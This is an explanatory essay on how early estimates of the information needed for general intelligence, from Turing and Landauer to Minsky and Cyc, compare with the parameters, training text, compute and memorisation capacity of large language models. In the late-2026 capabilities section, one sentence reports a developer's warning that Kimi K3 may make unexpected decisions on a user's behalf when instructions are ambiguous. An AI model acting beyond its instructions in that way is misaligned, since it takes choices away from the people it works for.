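# How well did early estimates of the information needed for general intelligence hold up?

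## What it means to state the requirements of intelligence in bits

Since 1950, researchers in computing, psychology and neuroscience have tried to work out how much information a machine would need to match a person in general intelligence, the ability to do most of the mental work a person can do, including work nobody prepared for. A requirement estimate is a figure for how much of something (facts, bits, synapses, arithmetic) general intelligence needs, without a prediction of when machines will achieve it. The psychologist Thomas Landauer published one in 1986. He explained why such figures are interesting with a question quoted in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1988): "How much would a robot need to know to match a person?"

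Published estimates differ widely. Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, expected about 10⁹ bits to be enough for the imitation game, a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person under questioning. Landauer's measurements of human memory gave about the same figure. The mathematician John von Neumann had estimated the memory of the nervous system at about 10²⁰ bits. Turing's figure is 125 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of what an ordinary phone holds, while von Neumann's would fill more than twelve million one-terabyte drives. Much of the gap arises because the estimates are of different quantities, though all are given in bits.

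### The units

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two bits pick out one of four equally likely alternatives, and three bits pick out one of eight. The psychologist George Miller gave the general rule in 1956 that each doubling of the alternatives adds one bit. Picking out one of N equally likely alternatives therefore takes log₂ N bits. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) illustrates this with the game of Twenty Questions, in which twenty well-chosen questions can separate 2²⁰ things, or about a million.

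The number of bits falls when some alternatives are likelier than others. A letter drawn at random from the alphabet carries about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26), but English is so predictable that a character of ordinary text carries only about 1 bit. Zheng and Meister use this figure to calculate that a fast typist produces 10 bits per second (two words a second × five characters a word × 1 bit a character). A computer normally stores each character in eight bits, so the same typing takes up 80 bits per second on a disk. Both rates are correct, but the lower one counts only the information that a good guesser could not have supplied.

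It is also easy to confuse the number of alternatives with the number of bits. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 survey of brain estimates for the Future of Humanity Institute includes one of 10⁸⁴³² bits, which they note is far beyond the physical limit on how much information matter can hold. That figure happens to equal the number of ways to choose 1,000 neurons out of 10¹¹. Specifying one of those alternatives takes about 28,000 bits, the base-2 logarithm of that number.

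An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10⁹ and 10²⁰ are eleven orders of magnitude apart.

The remaining units come from machine learning. A neural network is in effect a very long formula containing adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. The formula for a straight line, y = ax + b, has two parameters, a and b. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion. It is a large language model, a network trained to predict text and then usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Such a model processes text as tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word page is about 400 tokens.

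Computation has its own unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as multiplying 3.1 by 2.7. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token of training text. Training a model takes far more FLOP than using it once. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures the speed of computation.

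### Five quantities under one name

"How much information does intelligence need?" can refer to at least five quantities. The table gives rough values for a person who lives 100 years (3 × 10⁹ seconds) and for a 2024 language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. The model is small by current standards, but its figures are public.

| Quantity | One person | One language model |
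|---|---|---|
| Raw capacity | 5 × 10¹⁴ bits | 3 × 10¹¹ bits |
| Functional memory | 10⁹ to 3 × 10¹⁰ bits | about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits |
| Information in the learning procedure | at most 6 × 10⁹ bits | about 6 × 10⁴ bits |
| Information taken in | 3 × 10¹⁸ bits at the senses | 5 × 10¹⁴ bits |
| Operations performed | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 × 10²³ FLOP |

Raw capacity is the most information that the physical parts could hold. For the brain, Zheng and Meister multiply 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to each other, by 5 bits for the strength of each, which gives 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. They call this a vast overestimate because it treats every possible combination of strengths as a working brain. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022) gives a higher figure, about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits, by counting the 33 bits needed to specify which neuron each synapse connects to. The model's raw capacity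 is 8 billion parameters at 32 bits each, or about 2.6 × 10¹¹ bits.

Functional memory is the information a person has retained, as judged by their behaviour. Landauer tested what people remembered of texts, pictures and sounds, estimated that they retained about 2 bits per second, and extrapolated that rate over a lifetime. Zheng and Meister calculated an upper limit of 3 × 10¹⁰ bits by imagining a person who memorises 10 bits per second for a hundred years without sleeping.

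The nearest equivalent for language models comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so any success at predicting a string had to come from storage. As they enlarged the dataset, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their largest models had 1.5 billion parameters, so the value in the table is an extrapolation. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 bits to 32 raised the average stored by only 9 percent, from 3.51 bits to 3.83.

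The number of bits a model stores per parameter also depends on its training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a working range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

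The information in the learning procedure is the length of the instructions that turn experience into ability. Turing already treated it separately when he divided the making of an adult mind into its initial state, its education and its other experience. He proposed programming only a child's mind and then teaching it, and he compared the structure of this child machine to hereditary material. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ bases. Each base is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits, which gives the 6 × 10⁹ bits in the table. This estimate is high, since much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

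In *microgpt*, a post from February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fitted the whole algorithm for training and running a small language model into 200 lines of Python. At 40 characters a line, that is 8,000 bytes, or 64,000 bits. The comparison with the genome is loose, because the script relies on the Python language and an existing computer, while the genome has to build the body too. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026), a commentary on the script, allows that fitting the technology into 200 lines may be an oversimplification. Training a large model does take much more code, most of it there for speed.

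The amount of information taken in depends on where it is measured. By Zheng and Meister's figures, the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 × 10⁹ bits per second, the optic nerve behind them 10⁸ or less, and the person's behaviour reflects about 10. Over a century the senses deliver 3 × 10¹⁸ bits, while 10 bits per second gives the same 3 × 10¹⁰ as before. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) stresses that the 10 bits per second covers only information that changes the outcome of a task. The activities in Zheng and Meister's own table range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 50 for recognising objects. Von Neumann's 10²⁰ bits is also a measure of information taken in, because he added up a lifetime of nerve impulses and assumed that the brain keeps them all. The model's 15 trillion tokens, at about four characters each, make 6 × 10¹³ bytes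 of text, or 5 × 10¹⁴ bits.

The number of operations a machine performs is a different quantity from the information it holds, since it can do a lot of arithmetic on very little information. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. His estimate describes a computer that could do the same work as the brain, and he did not claim that the brain itself does this kind of arithmetic. Over a lifetime, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s adds up to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with two orders of magnitude of doubt on either side. By the rule of thumb, the model's training compute is 6 × 8 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

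The figures for one person therefore range from 10⁹ to 3 × 10¹⁸ bits depending on what is measured, even when everyone agrees on the facts, and the model's figures span nearly ten orders of magnitude. The choice of measure changes the forecast. If we compare raw capacities, the brain is about 2,000 times larger than this model, and the machine seems far too small. Yet the same model is already at the top of the human range for functional memory. It plainly cannot do everything a person can, which suggests that matching human functional memory is not enough.

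### Sufficient and necessary

The word "requirement" suggests a minimum, but almost none of the evidence is about minimums. A working brain shows that its synapses, genes and experience are sufficient given evolution's method of using them. A working language model shows the same for its parameters and text under current training methods. Carlsmith says that none of his methods is a direct guide to the smallest possible budget, and that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is strictly required.

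DeepSeek's models are a recent example of how a model can use more parameters than its performance requires. The company's 1.6-trillion-parameter model uses 49 billion of its parameters on any one token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published a few months later, describes a model that uses at most 16 billion and performs about as well as the larger one in the company's own tests. The developers partly credit better training data.

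Proving a minimum requires showing that no method could use less. This can be done for simple tasks. For example, a machine that has to recite any sequence of a billion coin tosses from memory needs at least a billion bits of storage, because no shorter code has a different value for every possible sequence. Nobody has a similar proof for general intelligence, where a machine might look up an answer, derive it, or do the task some other way.

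It is therefore easier to show that an estimate is too high than that it is too low. A machine that does the work with fewer bits than estimated refutes the estimate, but one that uses more does not, since someone may later build a machine that uses fewer. A machine that has the estimated amount and still fails proves very little, because the fault may lie in its software. Computers passed Turing's 10⁹ bits of storage long before any could hold a conversation, but that alone does not show that his number was too low.

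### How to judge an estimate

The most important question about an estimate is whether it measured the quantity that limited progress. If it didn't, a forecaster who relies on it will follow the wrong trend. Even an accurate estimate of storage is no use for forecasting if storage is cheap and nobody knows what to put in it. Turing took this view of his own figure, since he thought the hardware would probably arrive and the problem was mainly programming. Decades later, the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Carlsmith quotes, argued instead that computer power was the "pacing factor" for AI.

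The gap between an estimate and the outcome is only meaningful in orders of magnitude, and only when both refer to the same quantity. Because the evidence is lopsided, it is easier to show that an estimate is too high than that it is too low.

Most estimates also imply a method for getting the information into a machine. Counting the facts that an adult knows suggests that people could type them in, while measuring what a person learns in a lifetime suggests building a machine that learns. Even if an estimate was about right, it would have been a poor guide to what to build if the method it implied never produced a capable machine.

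The last test is whether the predicted date was right. Turing gave about fifty years and Landauer gave no date, so this test applies only to some estimates. A date depends on further assumptions, such as how fast hardware gets cheaper, and it can turn out right because two of those assumptions were wrong in opposite directions.

Some estimates will pass one or two of these tests by luck. The Future of Humanity Institute survey lists twelve figures for the brain's memory, and ten of them fall between 10⁹ and 10²⁰ bits. Suppose ten people each pick an exponent at random from that range, and the true value lies somewhere in the middle. Each person has a 2 in 11 chance of landing within one order of magnitude of it, so the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (9/11)¹⁰, or about 87 percent.

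An estimate is even more likely to seem right if the judge can choose which of the five quantities to compare it with after seeing the results. Landauer's figure of 10⁹ bits was an estimate of functional memory, so a language model whose file or training text was that size would not confirm it.

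## What large language models have needed

Two language models of similar ability can differ several hundredfold in size, so early estimates can't be checked against any single model. Developers can make up for fewer parameters with more training text, and for missing knowledge with a search tool. The published figures still give a usable range.

### Parameters, text and computation

The table covers models whose developers published both the parameter count and the amount of training text. GPT-2 and GPT-3 came from OpenAI, Chinchilla from DeepMind and Llama 3.1 from Meta. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives the token count for Llama 3.1. The newer figures come from DeepSeek's reports, *Kimi K2* (2025) by the Chinese company Moonshot, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models.

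The compute column uses the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. Two are the multiplication and addition that each parameter contributes to a prediction, and the other four are used to calculate how to correct that parameter. The column leaves out the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools.

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Size at 16 bits per parameter |
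|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | all | about 10 billion per pass | 9 × 10¹⁹ per pass | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ bits |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | all | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10¹² bits |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | all | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10¹² bits |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | all | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 × 10¹² bits |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹³ bits |
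| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 × 10¹² bits |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 × 10¹³ bits |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 748 billion | up to 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹³ bits |
| K2-Horizon 7B (2026) | 7 billion | all | 21.9 trillion | 9.2 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits |

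OpenAI published the size of GPT-2's dataset, 40 gigabytes, but not how many times training went through it, so the GPT-2 row counts the data only once.

In the last column, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 175 × 10⁹ × 16 = 2.8 × 10¹² bits, or 350 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's drive. The training text was larger. Its 300 billion tokens, at about four characters, or four bytes, each, come to 1.2 × 10¹² bytes, or roughly 10¹³ bits.

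Nearly all of the text used to train a large language model goes into teaching it to predict text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates the size of the training data for SmolLM3, a small open model, by counting four bytes per token. The main stage of training used 8 trillion tokens, or 32 terabytes. The data that taught the model to follow instructions came to 150 gigabytes, about 0.3 percent of all the text it was trained on.

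The "used per token" column matters because most of the largest open models are now mixtures of experts. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. In each layer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses six of 384 experts for each token, plus one that it always uses. A developer can therefore add parameters without adding much computation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about four times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, but took about a quarter of the compute to train.

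Developers have also come to use far more text for each parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. DeepMind used the same compute to train Chinchilla as it had for an earlier model of 280 billion parameters, but Chinchilla was a quarter of the size, was trained on about four times as much text, and performed better. It had 20 tokens per parameter, and the 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon has more than 3,000. K2-Horizon took about three times as much compute to train as GPT-3, although it is a much smaller model.

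GPT-2 wrote paragraphs that read well but correctly answered only about 4 percent of a set of questions people had typed into Google. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. It added two-digit numbers almost perfectly but got only about a tenth of five-digit sums right. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects where guessing gives 25 percent, GPT-3 scored 44 percent, Chinchilla 68 and Llama 3.1 405B 85. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 to carry out tasks with software tools, in real and simulated environments, as well as to answer questions. *DeepSeek-V4* reports an MMLU score of 90 for the Pro model before it was trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek judged that, after this training, the model was three to six months behind the best closed models at reasoning.

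The companies behind those closed models rarely publish comparable numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model to take more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is about 300 times GPT-3's compute and ten times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, though it expected OpenAI's next flagship to take more than either. These figures exclude the experiments that lead up to the final training run.

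Parameter counts for closed models are even less certain. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* infers them from how many obscure facts a model can recall. By this method, several closed models were plausibly larger than the largest open model available in April 2026, which had 1.6 trillion parameters, but each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token, according to its public description on Hugging Face.

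### How much knowledge a parameter holds

A file of 2.8 × 10¹² bits contains fewer bits of knowledge than that, because many of the digits in each parameter make no difference to the model's answers. Researchers measure what a network has retained by teaching it made-up facts, because they know exactly how much information those facts contain.

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how many bits of information a language model stores per parameter. They generated biographies of imaginary people, choosing each person's birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer at random. A university drawn from a list of 300 carries log₂ 300 = 8.2 bits, and all of one person's details carry about 48 bits. After training a model on the biographies, they looked at the probability it gave to each correct answer. A model that gives the right university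 a probability of 1 has stored all 8.2 bits. If the probability is 1/2, it has stored 7.2 bits, and if the probability is 1/300, it has stored none. They added up the bits for all the people and divided by the number of parameters.

Language models of very different sizes stored close to 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, provided that each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. Rounding every parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce this capacity. By this estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which is more than the facts in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined require. Models stored substantially more when each training document began with the name of its source website, because training could then favour the sites that were rich in facts.

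The higher figure of 3.6 bits from Morris and colleagues came from random strings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same procedure with random labels, where the model has to recall an arbitrary answer attached to each input. Across 96 training runs, the most a model stored rose by only 0.78 bits for each additional parameter. One likely reason is that the model must also learn to tell the inputs apart, and the measure does not count the information this takes.

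The number of bits stored per parameter therefore depends on the task, ranging from about 0.8 to 3.6. The experiments used models far smaller than GPT-3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the range from 2 to 3.6 holds at larger sizes, GPT-3 could store between 3.5 × 10¹¹ and 6.3 × 10¹¹ bits, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro between 3 × 10¹² and 6 × 10¹². Even the lower figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about a hundred times the 3 × 10¹⁰ bits that a person could memorise in a century without sleep.

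These figures are also far below the amount of information in the training text. At 1 bit per character, the training text of the 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon contains nearly 9 × 10¹³ bits, several thousand times what its parameters could hold. The model cannot have kept most of that text, so it must rely largely on patterns that many documents share. Morris and colleagues found that small models memorised individual examples until they reached capacity. When trained on more data than that, the models memorised less of each example and began to generalise.

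### The same ability from smaller models

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and scored 44 percent on MMLU. The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, released in 2024, has half a billion parameters and scores about 47 percent. Alibaba trained the family on up to 18 trillion tokens, 60 times as much text as GPT-3 had, but training the small model took only about a sixth of GPT-3's compute. At 16 bits per parameter, the small model occupies 8 × 10⁹ bits, or one gigabyte.

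GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored 70 percent on the same questions. In 2024 Microsoft's phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, came within about a point of that score and could run on a phone.

A small model that matches GPT-3's exam score doesn't necessarily match its other abilities, because developers now choose training text that resembles textbooks and exercises, which helps most with exam questions. Small models also often learn from large ones. Microsoft used text written by other language models, and Google trained two of its small Gemma 2 models by distillation, in which the small model learns to reproduce a larger model's probabilities for every possible next token. This gives the small model much more to learn from than the single token that came next in the text. A half-billion-parameter model shows that this size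 is enough to hold the ability, but not that anyone could have achieved it at that size without building bigger models first.

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) estimates how quickly the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance is falling. For each model, it estimates how many parameters a model from a reference family would need to match its test results. Capability density is that number divided by the tested model's actual parameter count. If a model with 4 billion parameters performs like a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3. The Tsinghua University researchers then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density reached by each date. Density doubled about every 3.3 months across 29 open models, according to the summary in *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026).

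That trend cannot last long. Doubling every 3.3 months multiplies density by more than 1,900 in three years, which would shrink a 7-billion-parameter model to under 4 million parameters. At 2 bits each, those could store less than one megabyte. *Densing Law of LLMs* nevertheless expects the trend to last for a considerable period, though it concedes that no one can yet measure a model's absolute ability and that the densities it reports are relative.

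Li illustrates the same law with a 7-billion-parameter model of 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model of 2023. That is a factor of ten in three years, or one doubling every eleven months. Even this slower rate would be a very large change by the standards of the early estimates. In a recent example among large models, Alibaba reports that its 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 matches its earlier Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters.

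Developers can also store each parameter less precisely. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Qwen3.5* (2026) that Qwen3.5 takes up 807 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) lists an 8-bit version at about half that size. It also lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which averages between 4 and 5 bits per parameter.

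When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded models' parameters to 4 bits each after training, the stored knowledge fell from 2 bits per parameter to about 0.7. DeepSeek and Moonshot instead apply the rounding during the later stages of training, so that the model can adapt to it. At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need about 1.1 × 10¹³ bits, a quarter of what they would need at 16 bits each. Storage per parameter probably can't fall much further, since 4 bits is already close to the 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge that a parameter seems able to hold.

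### What small models lose

Small models have kept up with large ones much better in reasoning than in recalling facts. DeepSeek tested four of its models the same way, before any training to follow instructions. Scores are percentages.

| Test | V4-Flash (284 billion) | V3.2 (671 billion) | V4.1-Flash (748 billion) | V4-Pro (1.6 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 28.3 | 42.3 | 55.2 |
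| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 68.3 | 65.5 | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 86.9 | 87.6 | 86.1 | 87.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.8 | 91.1 | 93.0 | 92.6 |

V4-Pro answers nearly twice as many factual questions as V4-Flash, but the two score almost the same on puzzles and school mathematics. Their scores are close partly because all four models get most of the easier reasoning questions right, which leaves little room for a larger model to do better. Size still helps on harder tests. V4-Pro beats V4-Flash by 64.5 to 57.4 on competition mathematics and by 29.8 to 25.4 on a more difficult set of puzzles. These gains are much smaller than the gain in factual recall.

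*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a partial remedy. The model has 748 billion parameters, and 196 billion of them form a separate memory that the network reads a little at a time, which takes almost no computation. The model now scores higher than V4-Pro on exam questions but still scores 13 points lower on SimpleQA.

Li's explanation is that a model can compress a skill but not an arbitrary fact, such as the year a museum opened, which does not follow from anything else. Even if the model can narrow the year to about 500 possibilities, identifying the right one takes 9 bits, however much training improves. Li wrote 1,400 questions about such facts, including the founding years of institutions and the research of little-known computer scientists, in seven grades of obscurity. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose nearly linearly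 with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91 percent of the variation between models. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used per token.

Li then tested whether newer models recall more facts at the same size. If the densing law applied to facts, scores should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

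There are two reasons not to treat the link between size and recall as a strict law. Li dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which builds some of the link into the test. And in DeepSeek's table, V4-Flash recalls slightly more than V3.2 with less than half the parameters, which DeepSeek credits to better data and training. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model stores less per parameter when each fact appears fewer times in its training data. The parameter count limits what a model can store, and older models were probably further below their limit.

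Even the largest models recall only a small part of what is on record. Li found that a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one work of a researcher whose papers had 10 to 50 citations. A study Li cites estimated that memorising every fact in Wikidata, the public database behind Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

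### Looking things up and reasoning for longer

A model doesn't have to store a fact that it can look up. With a search tool, the model writes a query, and a program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. Microsoft found that phi-3-mini did badly on trivia questions because it was too small to store many facts, and proposed giving it a search tool.

The newest models can process about a million tokens at a time, or some 2,500 pages. That much text takes up about 3 × 10⁷ bits on a disk, a tiny fraction of what the parameters hold, but it can be exactly the text the task requires. The model also needs working memory for the data it computes from the text. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes for each token of a long text, or about 7 × 10⁹ bits for a million tokens.

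Tools raised Kimi K3's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, from 43.5 percent to 56.0 percent, according to arxiviq's *Kimi K3*, a summary of Moonshot's technical report. Looking up facts accounts for only part of the gain, since tools in such tests usually include a way to run calculations. The same model scored 91.2 percent on BrowseComp, which asks for information that is hard to find on the web. Li also cites evidence that retrieval succeeds on little-known facts where a model's own memory fails.

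Longer reasoning can also make up for size, because a model that writes out intermediate steps can derive and check a result that it has not stored. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash reasons about as well as V4-Pro when it has a larger thinking budget, but still does worse on knowledge. Reasoning cannot supply a fact such as the museum's opening year if the model has not stored it. Running a model takes about two FLOP per active parameter per token, so V4-Flash can write nearly four tokens with the compute that V4-Pro uses for one.

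A model that looks up facts or derives them still needs the information. A search tool lets the model use facts stored in a library that someone else maintains, and derivation replaces storage with computation. This makes it hard to say what a count of facts or a measurement of memory should predict, since people also need to remember less when they can use a library.

### What models can do in late 2026

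The best models now perform at or above human level on most tests that researchers designed to be hard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports 98 percent on the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. It also reports 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games without instructions. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said the model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. The ARC-AGI-3 result is the most relevant to general intelligence because success requires handling something nobody prepared the model for.

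Models also do long pieces of professional work. In an example from Kimi (2026), Kimi K3 took about two hours to reproduce a set of known relations between the properties of neutron stars, which would normally take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. The model read more than 20 papers, wrote over 3,000 lines of code and found inconsistencies in published formulas. Moonshot, the model's developer, chose this example, so it doesn't show how often the model succeeds at such work.

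It is less clear whether models can do ordinary office work than whether they can do mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of whether a model can operate a computer, taking roughly 40 minutes per task.

Open models have other gaps. DeepSeek says that V4.1-Flash can handle everyday programming and office work but trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge, as one would expect if small models lose facts first. arxiviq reports that Kimi K3 scored 23.4 percent on CritPt, a test of research-level scientific reasoning, against 32.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous.

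Current models also do not learn from experience the way an employee does. Their parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, and *DeepSeek-V4* still lists online learning, in which a model keeps learning while in use, as future work. Whatever a model works out during a task is lost afterwards unless someone saves it as text for the model to read again.

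## Counting facts and rules

From the 1960s to the 1980s, many AI researchers expected to build an intelligent machine out of written statements. In this approach, known as symbolic AI, programmers express knowledge as statements in a formal language, such as that a person can't be in two places at once, and the program reasons by combining them. If intelligence consists mainly of such knowledge, we can estimate how much information it requires by counting the statements. The count also gives an estimate of the work involved, because someone has to type in each statement.

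The largest attempt was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 and worked on until his death in 2023. Lenat published figures for how many entries Cyc would need, how much labour they would take and when the system would begin to learn by itself, so his predictions are easier to check than most early estimates.

### Minsky's counts

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made an early count in his 1968 book *Semantic Information Processing*. He went through the kinds of things an ordinary person knows, such as the uses of a few thousand objects and facts about other people, and could find fewer than ten areas with more than ten thousand items each. He concluded that a machine would need about 100,000 pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, if properly organised, would be enough for a very great intelligence. He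 suggested that readers who disagreed multiply the figures by ten.

Minsky's later estimates were much higher. In *Commonsense-Based Interfaces* (2000), he supposed that a thousand common words each have links to thousands of other concepts, so language alone would take millions of units of knowledge. He expected vision, hearing, touch and social life to need similar amounts. In *Commonsense Knowledge and Reasoning*, a section of his 2006 book *The Emotion Machine*, he estimated perhaps a million items for each important realm of knowledge. He found it easy to name a dozen such realms but hard to name a hundred, so he put the total at "a few dozen millions" of items.

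The estimate had risen about three hundredfold, although the argument was almost the same. Most of the rise came from increasing the number of items per realm from ten thousand to a million. Minsky measured neither number. His figures for social knowledge show how rough the figure of a million is. He assumed that someone knows thousands of facts about each of ten or more close contacts, hundreds about each of a hundred or more other people, and at least ten about each of up to a thousand acquaintances. The low end is 1,000 × 10 + 100 × 100 + 10 × 1,000 = 30,000 items.

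It is also unclear what counts as one item. One of Minsky's examples is that you can pull an object with a string but not push it. A machine could store this as a fact about string, with separate facts about rope and ribbon, or it could derive all three from one rule about limp objects. General rules make the list much shorter, but using them takes more reasoning.

### The Knowledge Principle

Before Cyc, Lenat wrote two programs, AM and Eurisko, meant to make discoveries without help. AM started with 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding new ones. Both programs produced many surprising results and then stopped finding new ones. Lenat had expected computing time to be the limit, but in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), he and Feigenbaum blamed how little the programs knew at the start.

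Edward Feigenbaum had reached a similar view through Dendral, a program that works out a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements. For one chemical formula, nearly 43 million arrangements of the atoms were geometrically possible. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form reduced these to 14.7 million, and further chemical knowledge left about 1.07 million. Adding rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance measurements left a single candidate, so the program had almost nothing to search.

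Lenat and Feigenbaum generalised this into the Knowledge Principle, which holds that a program performs a complex task well mainly because of the specific knowledge it can apply. Their evidence came from expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow job such as diagnosing an infection. For many such jobs, a program needed only 50 to 1,000 if-then rules to perform competently. But the principle is hard to refute because it counts methods and rules of thumb as knowledge, along with facts.

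Expert systems failed badly outside their specialities. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. A person in an unfamiliar situation can draw on other knowledge. An engineer with a strange circuit, for example, can use general electronics, compare the current to water and look for leaks, or shake the device. Lenat and Feigenbaum's Breadth Hypothesis is that intelligent performance often requires falling back on more general knowledge or drawing an analogy with something specific from a distant field. They admitted that they had less evidence for it than for the Knowledge Principle.

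They also proposed that intelligence needs no sophisticated reasoning method that researchers had yet to discover. This assumption matters a great deal for the estimate because, if the reasoning methods already exist, the only large job left is to supply the knowledge, and the amount of knowledge determines how much work remains.

### How Cyc's builders wrote down common sense

Cyc originally stored its knowledge in frames, which are records that each describe one concept by its named properties. The frame for coke, the fuel, has entries for its colour, ingredients and the process that produces it. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) planned to work through a one-volume encyclopedia, starting with about 400 articles of very different types.

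The team had to write down the facts in an article and also whatever its author assumed that readers already knew, which was harder. The short article on coke, for example, does not explain why anyone would turn coal into coke and then use the coke to extract metal. Readers can work this out because they know that industrial processes normally produce something worth more than what goes into them.

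Filling the gaps between sentences could require even more knowledge. One of the team's examples said that Napoleon died on St Helena and Wellington was saddened. To see that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death, a machine must know that only living people react to events, and only to events they know about. It also needs a reason to think the news reached Wellington. The team traced this to people's tendency to pass on news about the famous, then to curiosity and the wish to seem important, and ended up writing a hierarchy of human goals.

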